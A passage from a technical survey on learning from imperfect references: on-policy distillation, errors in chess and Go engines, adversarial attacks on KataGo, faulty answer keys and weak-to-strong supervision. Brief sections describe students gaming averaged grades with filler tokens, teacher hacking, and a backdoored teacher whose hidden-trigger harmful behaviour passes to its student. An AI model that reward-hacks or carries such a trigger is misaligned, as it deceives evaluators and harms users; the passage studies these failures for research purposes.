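1. The teacher receives a wrong answer together with the correct result, and lists the errors with a short fix for each.
2. The program keeps the student's text up to the end of the paragraph with the last error.
3. The student reads the critique and writes a new ending.
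4. The teacher grades the new ending with the critique in view. The student trains on it without the critique, since it will have none when it is in use.

The teacher continued correctly 67% of the time from three-quarters of the way through the new endings, compared with 14% for the original endings. The 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 54.7% accuracy on six math benchmarks, compared with 50.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation.

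The critique matters more than the correct result. Removing the result lowered the student's score by 0.9 points, while removing the critique and keeping the result lowered it by 5.9, to below that of ordinary distillation. With only the result, the student had probably learned to state the given answer without deriving it. Having the teacher write the new ending lowered the score by 0.7 points, which is close to the variation between training runs.

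### When only the teacher can finish

A teacher may also recommend a step that is correct but too difficult for the student to continue from. To test how often the teacher's advice helps, Sabbaghi and colleagues took 512 answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter student and found the token in each where the student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher disagreed most. They replaced that token with the teacher's top choice and had the student finish the answer. This turned 9.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.8% from right to wrong.

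They also constructed an example in which learning from a better teacher makes the student worse. A task offers a safe route and a difficult one. In one version, the student takes the difficult route 10% of the time. It succeeds on 10% of its difficult attempts and 90% of its safe ones, or 82% overall. The teacher takes the difficult route 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time on either route. The example assumes that distillation moves all the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at the same rate.

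| Distance moved towards the teacher | Takes the difficult route | Succeeds on it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| One quarter | 30% | 30% | 72% |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Three quarters | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The student starts attempting the difficult route long before it can finish it. It gets back to 82% only after covering seven-eighths of the distance, and a small student may never get that far. Adding an outcome reward does not always solve the problem. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any fixed distillation weight, there is a version of this task where a small update on the combined objective lowers the student's success.

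### Advantage-based distillation

Their remedy, published in October 2026, is to ask whether the teacher's choice helps this particular student. Ordinary forward-KL distillation maximizes the average of ln S(a) over the teacher's choices, in the states that the student reaches. The new method, AOPD, multiplies each term by an advantage:

sum of T(a) × A(a) × ln S(a).

A(a) is the advantage of action *a* when the student finishes the answer itself after taking it. In the example, the difficult route's advantage is 0.10 − 0.82 = −0.72, and the safe route's is +0.08. With a step size of 0.1 in the paper's update formulas, ordinary distillation lowers the student's success rate from 82% to 77%, while AOPD raises it to 88%. The AOPD student takes the difficult route less often and succeeds on it 17% of the time instead of 10%.

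Measuring each advantage directly would require many new rollouts from every token. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead estimate the whole sum from the final results of the student's ordinary attempts. If an attempt scores above the average of the other attempts at the same problem, training reinforces its tokens, most strongly those the teacher also rates highly, and discourages the teacher's alternatives. If it scores lower, training does the reverse. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, so they limit the weight of any one token.

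AOPD therefore combines decision grades with outcomes, so unlike plain distillation, it requires problems whose answers a program can check. Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a problem when all attempts get the same result.

The table shows the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter student after training on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

| Training | Open-Thoughts | AIME'24 | AMC | HMMT |
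|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 14.7% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 71.8% | 22.3% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Distillation, forward KL | 73.2% | 32.1% | 61.8% | 16.0% |
| Distillation plus outcomes (KDRL) | 72.8% | 25.0% | 55.8% | 12.1% |
| AOPD | 78.4% | 35.0% | 65.1% | 15.8% |

Adding the two objectives together, as KDRL does, worked less well than distillation alone on all four tests. AOPD scored highest on three of them. The methods used different sampling settings, which may account for some of the difference. On coding, AOPD scored higher than ordinary distillation on one benchmark, at 74.4% against 71.3%, and slightly lower on another that covers seven programming languages.

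### A teacher that has seen the answer

A model can also teach itself if one copy is given the solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts the solution in the teacher's prompt, whereas ReTeach keeps it hidden from the teacher. The student copy gets only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher copy is instructed to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way, and it supplies probabilities for each token of the student's answer.

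On a 4-billion-parameter model, this matched GRPO while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. Most of the reduction came from cutting answers off at 1,024 tokens, which was possible because the grades do not depend on a final result. GRPO needed up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

The method improves some models more than others. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' tests, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME'24 from 27.5% to 41.7%, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model's only from 14.7% to 15.6%. AOPD with the same kind of teacher raised the two models' scores to 52.1% and 35.0%. On 50 biology questions, however, AOPD lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 36% to 32%, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 44%.

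A teacher that knows the solution is a privileged reference, so the imitation gap applies here too. The teacher can also give its largest grades to trivial differences. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined the token where teacher and student disagreed most in programs written by the student. In 45% to 71% of cases, that token was unrelated to the program's logic, such as part of a comment. It was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9%. Even so, replacing that one token and letting the student continue gave a correct program 9.9% of the time, not far below the 13.3% when the teacher wrote the rest. This may be because even a changed comment can start the student on a different approach.

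### How far the student can get

Distillation mostly makes a student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, each student made 32 or 48 attempts at every test problem. In all 27 combinations of student, benchmark and training method, the trained student's single-attempt accuracy stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in those earlier attempts.

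That ceiling is generous, since a student that solves a problem 5% of the time will solve it at least once in 48 attempts about 91% of the time. Better evidence is that problems the student had never solved supplied at most an eighth of the improvement. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Distilled models were well ahead of the untrained model with up to 64 attempts, but the untrained model eventually caught up.

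There are exceptions. When the 4-billion-parameter student could reason at length before answering, the share of AIME 2026 problems it solved at least once rose from 40% to 70%.

The teacher's ability is a second limit, because a student that matches the teacher gets a grade of zero on every token, whether the token is right or wrong. MiMo-V2-Flash slightly exceeded its specialist teachers on five of seven benchmarks, but small students stay far below their teachers. The table shows the small students' accuracy as a share of their teachers' accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks.

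| Student | Answering directly | Reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 92% | 76% |
| 1.7B | 74% | 46% |
| 0.6B | 55% | 34% |

The students that reasoned at length often failed to stop. Within the first ten training steps, the share of answers in which the smallest student ended its reasoning fell from 58% to 11%. In answers that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability for the end-of-reasoning marker typically stayed at or below about one in ten million, so the grades did not encourage stopping. Training kept the stops that followed right answers and removed most of the others. Only 4% of the smallest student's original stops had followed a right answer, so few remained. In its unfinished answers, it often wrote the correct value early and then kept going.

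Averaging the grades can also reward answers of the wrong length, even though Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable". The lab's reason is that a low value always means the teacher finds the student's behavior likely. If the grades in a bad 100-token answer add up to −20, the average is −0.2, and adding 900 filler tokens graded zero raises it to −0.02. Wang and colleagues observed students adding filler until they reached the length limit, and accuracy collapsed while the average grade rose. Other students learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop. Both faults come from the averaging, whereas in teacher hacking the student exploits the teacher's errors. Limiting the size of each token's grade prevented both faults.

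## Where strong references are wrong

The best chess and Go programs still make mistakes, as their games against themselves show. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, points out that with perfect play, either the same side would win every game or every game would be a draw. Instead, the programs produce a mixture of results. A developer needs evidence from outside the program to find out which moves were wrong.

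### Exact solutions

Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces and stored the solutions in databases called endgame tablebases. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three and four pieces. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The table covers the 4,733,080 positions with a king and a pawn on each side in which a mistake is possible.

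| Network | Elo rating | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1717 | 474,896 (10.0%) | 41,763 (0.9%) |
| Best available in May 2021 | 3062 | 20,884 (0.44%) | 423 (0.009%) |

Search usually corrects the network, but a short search can replace a right choice with a wrong one. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, Leela's gives each move a probability and each position a value. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gives the pawn move a slightly higher probability (35.6% against 34.8%) but gives the position after the king move a higher value (0.146 against 0.105). The search relies on those values, so it chose the king move at every search length up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 it had looked far enough ahead to confirm the win, and from 2,700 it chose the pawn move. A grader that used 1,000 simulations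 would have marked the winning move as a mistake. In another position, both the probabilities and the values favored a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to reject it.

The network made more mistakes in rarer kinds of position. Haque, Wei and Müller grouped won positions by the number of plies to checkmate, and drawn positions by the longest checkmate that a wrong move would allow. Groups with fewer positions had higher error rates. With a queen against a rook, where only 3.4% of the positions are draws, the network erred in 2% of the draws and 0.15% of the wins. This is probably because rare positions also seldom come up in the games a network trains on, but the study counted positions in the tablebase and did not check the training games.

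Different chess engines make mistakes in different kinds of positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller) compares the moves the two programs chose without search in endgames with three to five pieces. Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. In won positions, Stockfish erred seven times as often as Leela when each side had a rook (1.63% against 0.23%), while Leela erred four times as often as Stockfish with a queen and a rook against a pawn (1.14% against 0.26%). Both engines make fewer mistakes in normal use because they search, and even a search of 400 positions greatly reduced their mistakes in the four sets of endgames where it was tested.

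In Go, exact solutions exist for some endgame puzzles that split into separate small areas. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 such puzzles to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. White wins each puzzle by half a point with perfect play, so a tiny mistake loses the game. With 100 simulations per move, KataGo's strong network found a winning first move 73.6% of the time. As the search grew to 102,400 simulations, its success rate rose at first and then fell.

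One Go puzzle has a single winning move, which KataGo never chose, even with more than 200,000 simulations. It switched between three losing moves and estimated its chance of winning at below 40% for every move it considered, although the winning move guarantees a win. Husna and Müller found that KataGo struggles with long corridors of nearly equal value, where it often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less.

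KataGo also played complete endgames against the exact solver, starting from positions that KataGo could win with correct play. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games in one set and in all the games in an easier set. The puzzles have an unusual structure, so these figures are not estimates of how often KataGo errs in ordinary games.

### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

No exact solution exists for a full game of Go, but one program can learn to exploit another's mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to do this against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use the network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves. After training with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which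 KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. If KataGo had graded these games, it would have found almost no fault with the moves that lost them, and an agent trained on its grades could learn to play the same way. More search helped only partly, as KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when running 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

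Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would be expected to win almost none. Humans did better with the same strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

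KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a retrained network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense at a later stage, along with two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. All the attacks in the table use some form of the ring.

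| Defended program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The adversary in the first row won only 27% of its games at 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*. Another adversary played the program that had gone through nine rounds of retraining, and won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The December 2023 version also had a weakness that does not involve rings. It would give away two stones for no reason when the rules prevented it from recapturing, and it lost 91% of games this way at 512 simulations.

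KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which might learn to judge groups of stones by local patterns that fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer failed too, so they suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier account of KataGo's development, listed large fights and unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern Go programs.

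### Results that contradict expert opinion

Human experts have also served as references, and programs have changed some of their judgments. For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position if the opponent fails to hit it. TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself, rated splitting the two rearmost checkers higher. Tesauro (1995) recounts in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that after a magazine published the program's analysis in 1992, a few leading players tried the split and did well in tournaments. Others followed until slotting had virtually disappeared. A grader that measured agreement with experts before 1992 would have marked TD-Gammon down for choosing the better opening.

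The evidence for the change was not fully independent of TD-Gammon. The published analysis used rollouts in which TD-Gammon played both sides, so it partly measured which opening suited the program's own style. The tournament results did not depend on the program's judgment, but they came from few games and were heavily affected by luck with the dice. The account also comes from Tesauro, who created the program.

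In another case, the rollouts are the only evidence. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's rollouts rated a different play almost a tenth of a point better. Tesauro acknowledges that the program's estimate for a single position is often wrong by at least that much, but says it can still rank moves correctly because the candidate plays lead to similar positions, and its errors on similar positions tend to be similar. If two plays are really worth 0.30 and 0.20 points and both estimates are 0.12 too high, the estimates are 0.42 and 0.32, and the difference is still 0.10. A decision's grade is also a difference between two estimates, so it can be more accurate than either one. It is unreliable when the error in one estimate is much larger than the error in the other.

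AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, also looked wrong to experts at first. Fan Hui, a professional player, thought it was odd but later found it beautiful. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that the program's creative moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. AlphaGo won the game, but a single win is weak evidence that the move was good.

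The fourth game shows how a result can mislead. Commentators called Lee's 78th move brilliant, and it won him the game. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, studied the game afterwards and became convinced that the move would not have worked against correct play. It succeeded because AlphaGo replied with a mistake.

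Later analysis gives better support for move 37. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would first have exchanged another pair of moves and then played the same move. But KataGo's design is based on AlphaGo's successors, so the two programs could make the same mistake.

### Errors in answer keys and judges

If the answer key is wrong, an agent loses marks for giving the right answer. This matters most when the agent is nearly always right. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) consists of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, supplied by experts. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right without human hints. A single error in the answer key, if the error fell on one of those 49, would lower the score by two percentage points and double the number of apparent failures from one to two.

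As agents improve, a growing share of their apparent failures will be errors in the reference. Suppose an agent is right on 98% of problems and the answer key on 96%, and their errors are independent. About 6% of the agent's answers will then be marked wrong, and the agent will be right in about two-thirds of those cases. Graders can find these errors by rechecking every answer marked wrong. But rechecking only those answers can only raise the score, because it misses the problems where the agent and the key have the same wrong answer.

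A model that judges answers adds its own errors, even when the reference answer is sound. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. The judge rejected an answer the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one they rejected in 0.9%, so it passed 62.1% of the answers while the humans passed 72.0%. One cause of the gap was that the judge rejected accurate answers that were less specific than the official ones.

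Sometimes a model also supplies the reference labels, a problem that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges in its own benchmark. Humans labeled 15 of its 54 directories of test material. The researchers then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human scores on average, and used it to label the other 39. For most of the benchmark, a judge's score therefore measures agreement with another model. If the two models share a misconception, the judge's resulting errors are scored as correct.

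### Testing a reference

The simplest test of a reference is to give it more time and see which verdicts change. KataGo's opening books for the small 9×9 board, which store its analysis of many openings, grew by about 70% in February 2026. The extra analysis changed the verdicts on some lines from a draw to a win or a loss, and on others from a win or a loss to a draw.

A verdict may still be wrong even if deeper search doesn't change it, as in the puzzle that KataGo failed to solve with 200,000 simulations. Deeper search can also make a verdict worse. In another of Husna and Müller's puzzles, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 simulations and later switched to a losing one.

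A second reference can expose errors that more search would miss. If Stockfish and Leela made their mistakes independently at the rates measured without search, both would be wrong in only about 0.02% of won endgame positions. When they disagree, a developer still has to find out which one is right. Errors are also often not independent. Leela Zero has the same weakness as KataGo in ring positions, so consulting it about them would be little help. The transformer also misjudged the rings, even though it used a different type of network and trained only on its own games.

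Comparing the reference's estimates with actual results exposes large errors quickly and does not require another reference. If a program estimates a 99% chance of winning each of three separate games, it should lose two or more in only about one of every 3,400 such sets of three. Small errors take hundreds of games to detect.

The results also have to come from games that reach the positions the reference misjudges. KataGo's predictions were much more accurate in games against itself than in games it lost to the adversary, so self-play would not have revealed how badly it misjudged rings. Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before their adversary did.

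Training an adversary is therefore a stronger test, but an adversary's failure to find a weakness does not prove there is none. During the nine rounds of attack and retraining, three versions of KataGo held up fairly well against the adversaries trained to beat them. The last adversary, which trained for longer, beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three had been no more robust than the final version, and the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

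## How the reference's errors pass to the agent

An agent trained on a reference's grades picks up some but not all of the reference's mistakes. The one-step bound limits how much the agent can lose by following a flawed reference, but it doesn't predict which mistakes the agent will pick up. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving teachers a known error and measuring how often their students acquired it.

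### A planted error

The task was to score eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and return the scores as a list. Li and colleagues trained each teacher on examples in which about a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended their lists one item early in 19% to 22% of answers. The students had learned the task from complete lists and made this error at most once in about 800 answers.

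Each student then trained for 42 steps with on-policy distillation. One version minimized forward KL and the other reverse KL, with the same prompts and settings. The table gives the rise in the student's error rate, in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise with forward KL | Rise with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 13.4 | Under 0.05 |
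| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 19.7 | Under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3.1-32B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

Other errors also passed to the student under forward KL but not under reverse KL. When the teacher sometimes repeated an item's identifier, forward KL raised the student's error rate by 19.9 points in one pair of models and 14.3 in another, while reverse KL raised it in neither. When the teacher sometimes wrote a database query that asked for two results instead of one, the student reached the teacher's error rate after 84 steps with forward KL, but had not picked up the error after 210 steps with reverse KL.

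The students trained with reverse KL still learned from their teachers. The Qwen3 student moved closer to its teacher on the scores themselves with reverse KL than with forward KL. Among the saved versions of the forward-KL students, 21 made a planted error at least 5% of the time. For each of these, Li and colleagues found a reverse-KL version that made the error much less often and whose task quality was higher or at most one point lower.

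### Why forward KL passes on rare errors faster

Both kinds of training are complete only when the student matches the teacher, errors included, so they differ in speed. Suppose that after the seventh item the teacher ends the list with probability q and the student with probability p. The student's log-odds of ending it are ln(p / (1 − p)). At a learning rate of 1, each visit to this point raises them by

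reverse KL: 2 × p × (1 − p) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p)

forward KL: 2 × (q − p).

Reverse KL averages over the student's own choices, so a choice that the student almost never makes has almost no weight. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the log-odds are −1.39 and −7.26. The push from reverse KL is then 2 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 × 5.88, or about 0.008, while the push from forward KL is 2 × 0.1993, or about 0.4. The difference shrinks quickly as the student's own error rate rises:

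| Student's error rate | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 3% | 0.122 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.20 |

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL update at the error decision to the size of the forward-KL update, without changing its direction or any other update. The Qwen3 student then ended its list early in 20% of answers and the Llama student in 24%. Just tripling that update raised the rate by 7 points on Qwen3. Shrinking the forward-KL update at the error decision to the size of the reverse-KL update roughly halved the transfer on Qwen3 and stopped it on Llama.

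The formula correctly predicts which method passes on the error and what rate the student eventually reaches, but not how long this takes. For the main Qwen3 test, it predicts a rise of 1.7 points with reverse KL, but there was almost no rise. It also predicts that no run will reach an error rate of 10% within 210 steps, but some did. One reason is that the formula treats each decision separately, while in a real network an update for one decision also changes others.

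The same factor should slow the learning of good habits that the student rarely shows. This is why a student that almost never writes "Wait" after a mistake learns little from a teacher that often would write it.

### How errors get through reverse KL

A student that shows no trace of the error after a short run may still acquire it with longer training. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs reached roughly the teacher's error rate, and the other five stayed near zero. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs also reached about the teacher's rate.

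A student that already makes the reference's error occasionally can start making it much more often within 42 training steps. Training with reverse KL raised the error rate by 1 percentage point in a Qwen3 student that began at 0.05%, and by 11.7 points in one that began at 0.11%. In a second pair of models, the threshold for the starting rate was between 0.09% and 0.33%. A developer can easily miss an error this rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 800 answers has a 45% chance of containing no errors, and a developer needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

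When a reference corrects an agent's common mistake, the agent can also learn an error it rarely made before. Li and colleagues prepared a student that often wrote lists with too many items but never too few. As the flawed teacher corrected the long lists, the student also began to end lists one item early, in 9% of answers. A teacher without the planted error corrected the long lists just as well and did not make the student end lists early.

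These tests cover single decisions and small amounts of training. In a mathematics run with about 57 times the update budget, the student adopted many of its teacher's natural phrases, including some it had not used in any of 1,024 answers before the run.

Behavior deliberately planted in the reference can also pass to the agent. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes a teacher trained to behave harmfully whenever a prompt contains a hidden trigger. A student without this behavior acquired it from prompts that contained the trigger, while becoming better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger. Limiting the size of the token grades delayed the transfer in some models but did not reliably prevent it.

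Models are often tested with greedy decoding, in which they always write the most likely next token, and such tests can miss an inherited error. If a student ends its list early 13% of the time, continuing is still more likely, so the test doesn't show the error. After forward-KL training, 99.7% of the Qwen3 student's greedy lists were valid. The inherited error lowered this share by a few points in the Llama and Olmo students, so greedy tests can detect the error, but not reliably. Li and colleagues recommend also testing on answers sampled at the model's normal probabilities.

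### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

A method called ExOPD tries to take the student past its teacher by exaggerating the differences between the teacher and the student's starting version. If T, S and B are the probabilities of a token under the teacher, the current student and the starting version, its grade is

ln(T / S) + (λ − 1) × ln(T / B).

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives ordinary distillation. The method's default is 1.25, and any value above 1 exaggerates the teacher's differences from the student's starting version, including the teacher's errors. If the teacher errs 20% of the time and the student starts at 1%, a λ of 1.4 gives the student a target error rate of 47%. In the experiment, a Qwen3 student's error rate started at 1.3% and rose by 19.8 points with λ = 1 and by 48.1 points with λ = 1.4. Except in one run, extrapolation (λ above 1) did not introduce the error where ordinary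 reverse KL had not passed it on.

Extrapolation can also improve the student if its answers are allowed to be long enough. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 student on mathematics and tested it on problems from two years of the AIME competition. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased its accuracy from 39.6% to 45.4% with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, but lowered it from 37.3% to 32.1% with a limit of about 16,000. Extrapolation made the answers longer, and the share cut off at the lower limit rose from 35% to 71%. Even the student's best score was well below the 57% its teacher reached under the lower limit.

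### Teacher hacking

Behavior that is likely under the teacher is not necessarily good, although Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable". *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the probabilities that teachers gave to right and wrong answers to the same questions. On some tasks, the wrong answer had the higher probability more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced that share by only a few percentage points.

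Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether a student can exploit such flaws. They used a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, to stand in for the truth. A smaller teacher learned from the oracle's answers, and a student learned from the teacher, so they could measure the student's distance from both. They define teacher hacking as the student getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. Unlike ordinary overfitting, where a model improves only on its training examples, teacher hacking brings the student closer to the teacher on new prompts too.

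This happened when the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers. The student's distance from the oracle first fell and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. More varied prompts and several answers per prompt reduced the effect. It did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass, or when training lasted only one to three passes.

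On-policy distillation uses new answers from the student, so these results partly support the Lab's claim. But Tiapkin and colleagues note that teacher hacking can also occur because the student starts out closer to the truth than its teacher. ErrOPD contains such a case. The Qwen3 student initially ended 1.3% of its lists early, compared with 19.4% for its teacher, and on-policy training with reverse KL raised the student's rate to the teacher's. Using new answers stops the student from exploiting gaps in a fixed dataset but cannot correct errors in the grades.

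### When the agent ends up better than its reference

A student can also surpass its references just by imitating them, if they make different errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose their most likely move. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

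Zhang and colleagues prove that a model cannot beat its best expert if it chooses each move exactly as often as its experts do on average, because its expected result is then the average of theirs. Always choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote instead. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, while the rest split evenly among six bad ones. A model that copies these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that picks the most popular move always finds it. If the other 60% all make the same bad move, however, picking the most popular move always fails.

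The benefit came mostly from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, choosing the most likely move raised the 1000 model's winning chances by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model gained less because the players it was trained on chose more similar moves. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but the difference between 1500 and 2000 players may not be random slips.

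The planted error in ErrOPD follows the same rule. An error that the teacher makes 20% of the time is a minority choice, so greedy decoding removes it. But after forward-KL training with a teacher that ended its lists early 78% of the time, only 16% to 21% of the student's greedy answers were readable lists.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

A strong student can improve on a weaker model that supervises it because it already knows much of what it needs. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for humans who supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model learned a task from correct labels and then labeled new examples, and a much larger model trained on those labels. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

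gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would score 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

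The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when the gap in ability was large, their accuracy often rose and then fell during training. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. On language tasks with the weakest supervisor, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

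Students gained less when they could easily predict the supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students ended up far more accurate than their labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly and barely improved on it. In the most extreme test, each prompt contained the supervisor's answer, and the student recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% normally. Adding the reward for confidence raised this to only 4.6%. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human errors.

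*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from later theory for the students' success: greater capacity, stronger penalties on complicated solutions during training, and stopping before the student has learned the errors. Li and Cai (2026) describe a more general condition in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They prove that, for a class of simple learners, the student inherits only the part of the supervisors' error that it can represent. In their example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

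The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how differences in knowledge could let a student with 60% accuracy reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. Li and Cai cite its evidence that the student's gain depends on these differences as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

Systematic errors remain the main obstacle. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, a student trained on biased labels does not converge to the truth, even with more labels of the same kind. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that weakly supervised students still perform worse than those trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do much more harm when new tasks differ from those the supervisor was trained on.

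### Remedies for inherited errors

Adding outcome rewards has the most direct experimental support. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) trains a student on both a teacher's choices and the student's own rewards. In one test on four Atari games, deliberately damaged teachers scored 42% of their original score. Students trained by two kinds of plain distillation reached 48% and 52%, and those that also used their own rewards reached 69%. The gains were smaller on three other games, where the students reached 69%, 63% and 83%, compared with 69%, 56% and 80% for their damaged teachers.

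Advantage-based distillation also lets outcomes override the teacher's signal. Both methods can correct only errors that change the measured result. A program that counts the items would catch all the short lists in ErrOPD, but a program that checks only the accuracy of the listed scores would miss them.

Using several references helps if they make different mistakes, as the chess players in *Transcendence* did. But comparing the references doesn't reveal errors they share. Suppose two references value a move at 0.70 and 0.60. They differ by 0.10 whether the true value is 0.65 or 0.45, although in the second case both are much too high. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabeled examples cannot, in general, distinguish such cases. A few correct labels can, and the number needed depends on how many references the developer must choose among, not on the size of the student. In Go, several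 programs have the same weakness in ring positions, and the results of games that reach those positions would serve as correct labels.

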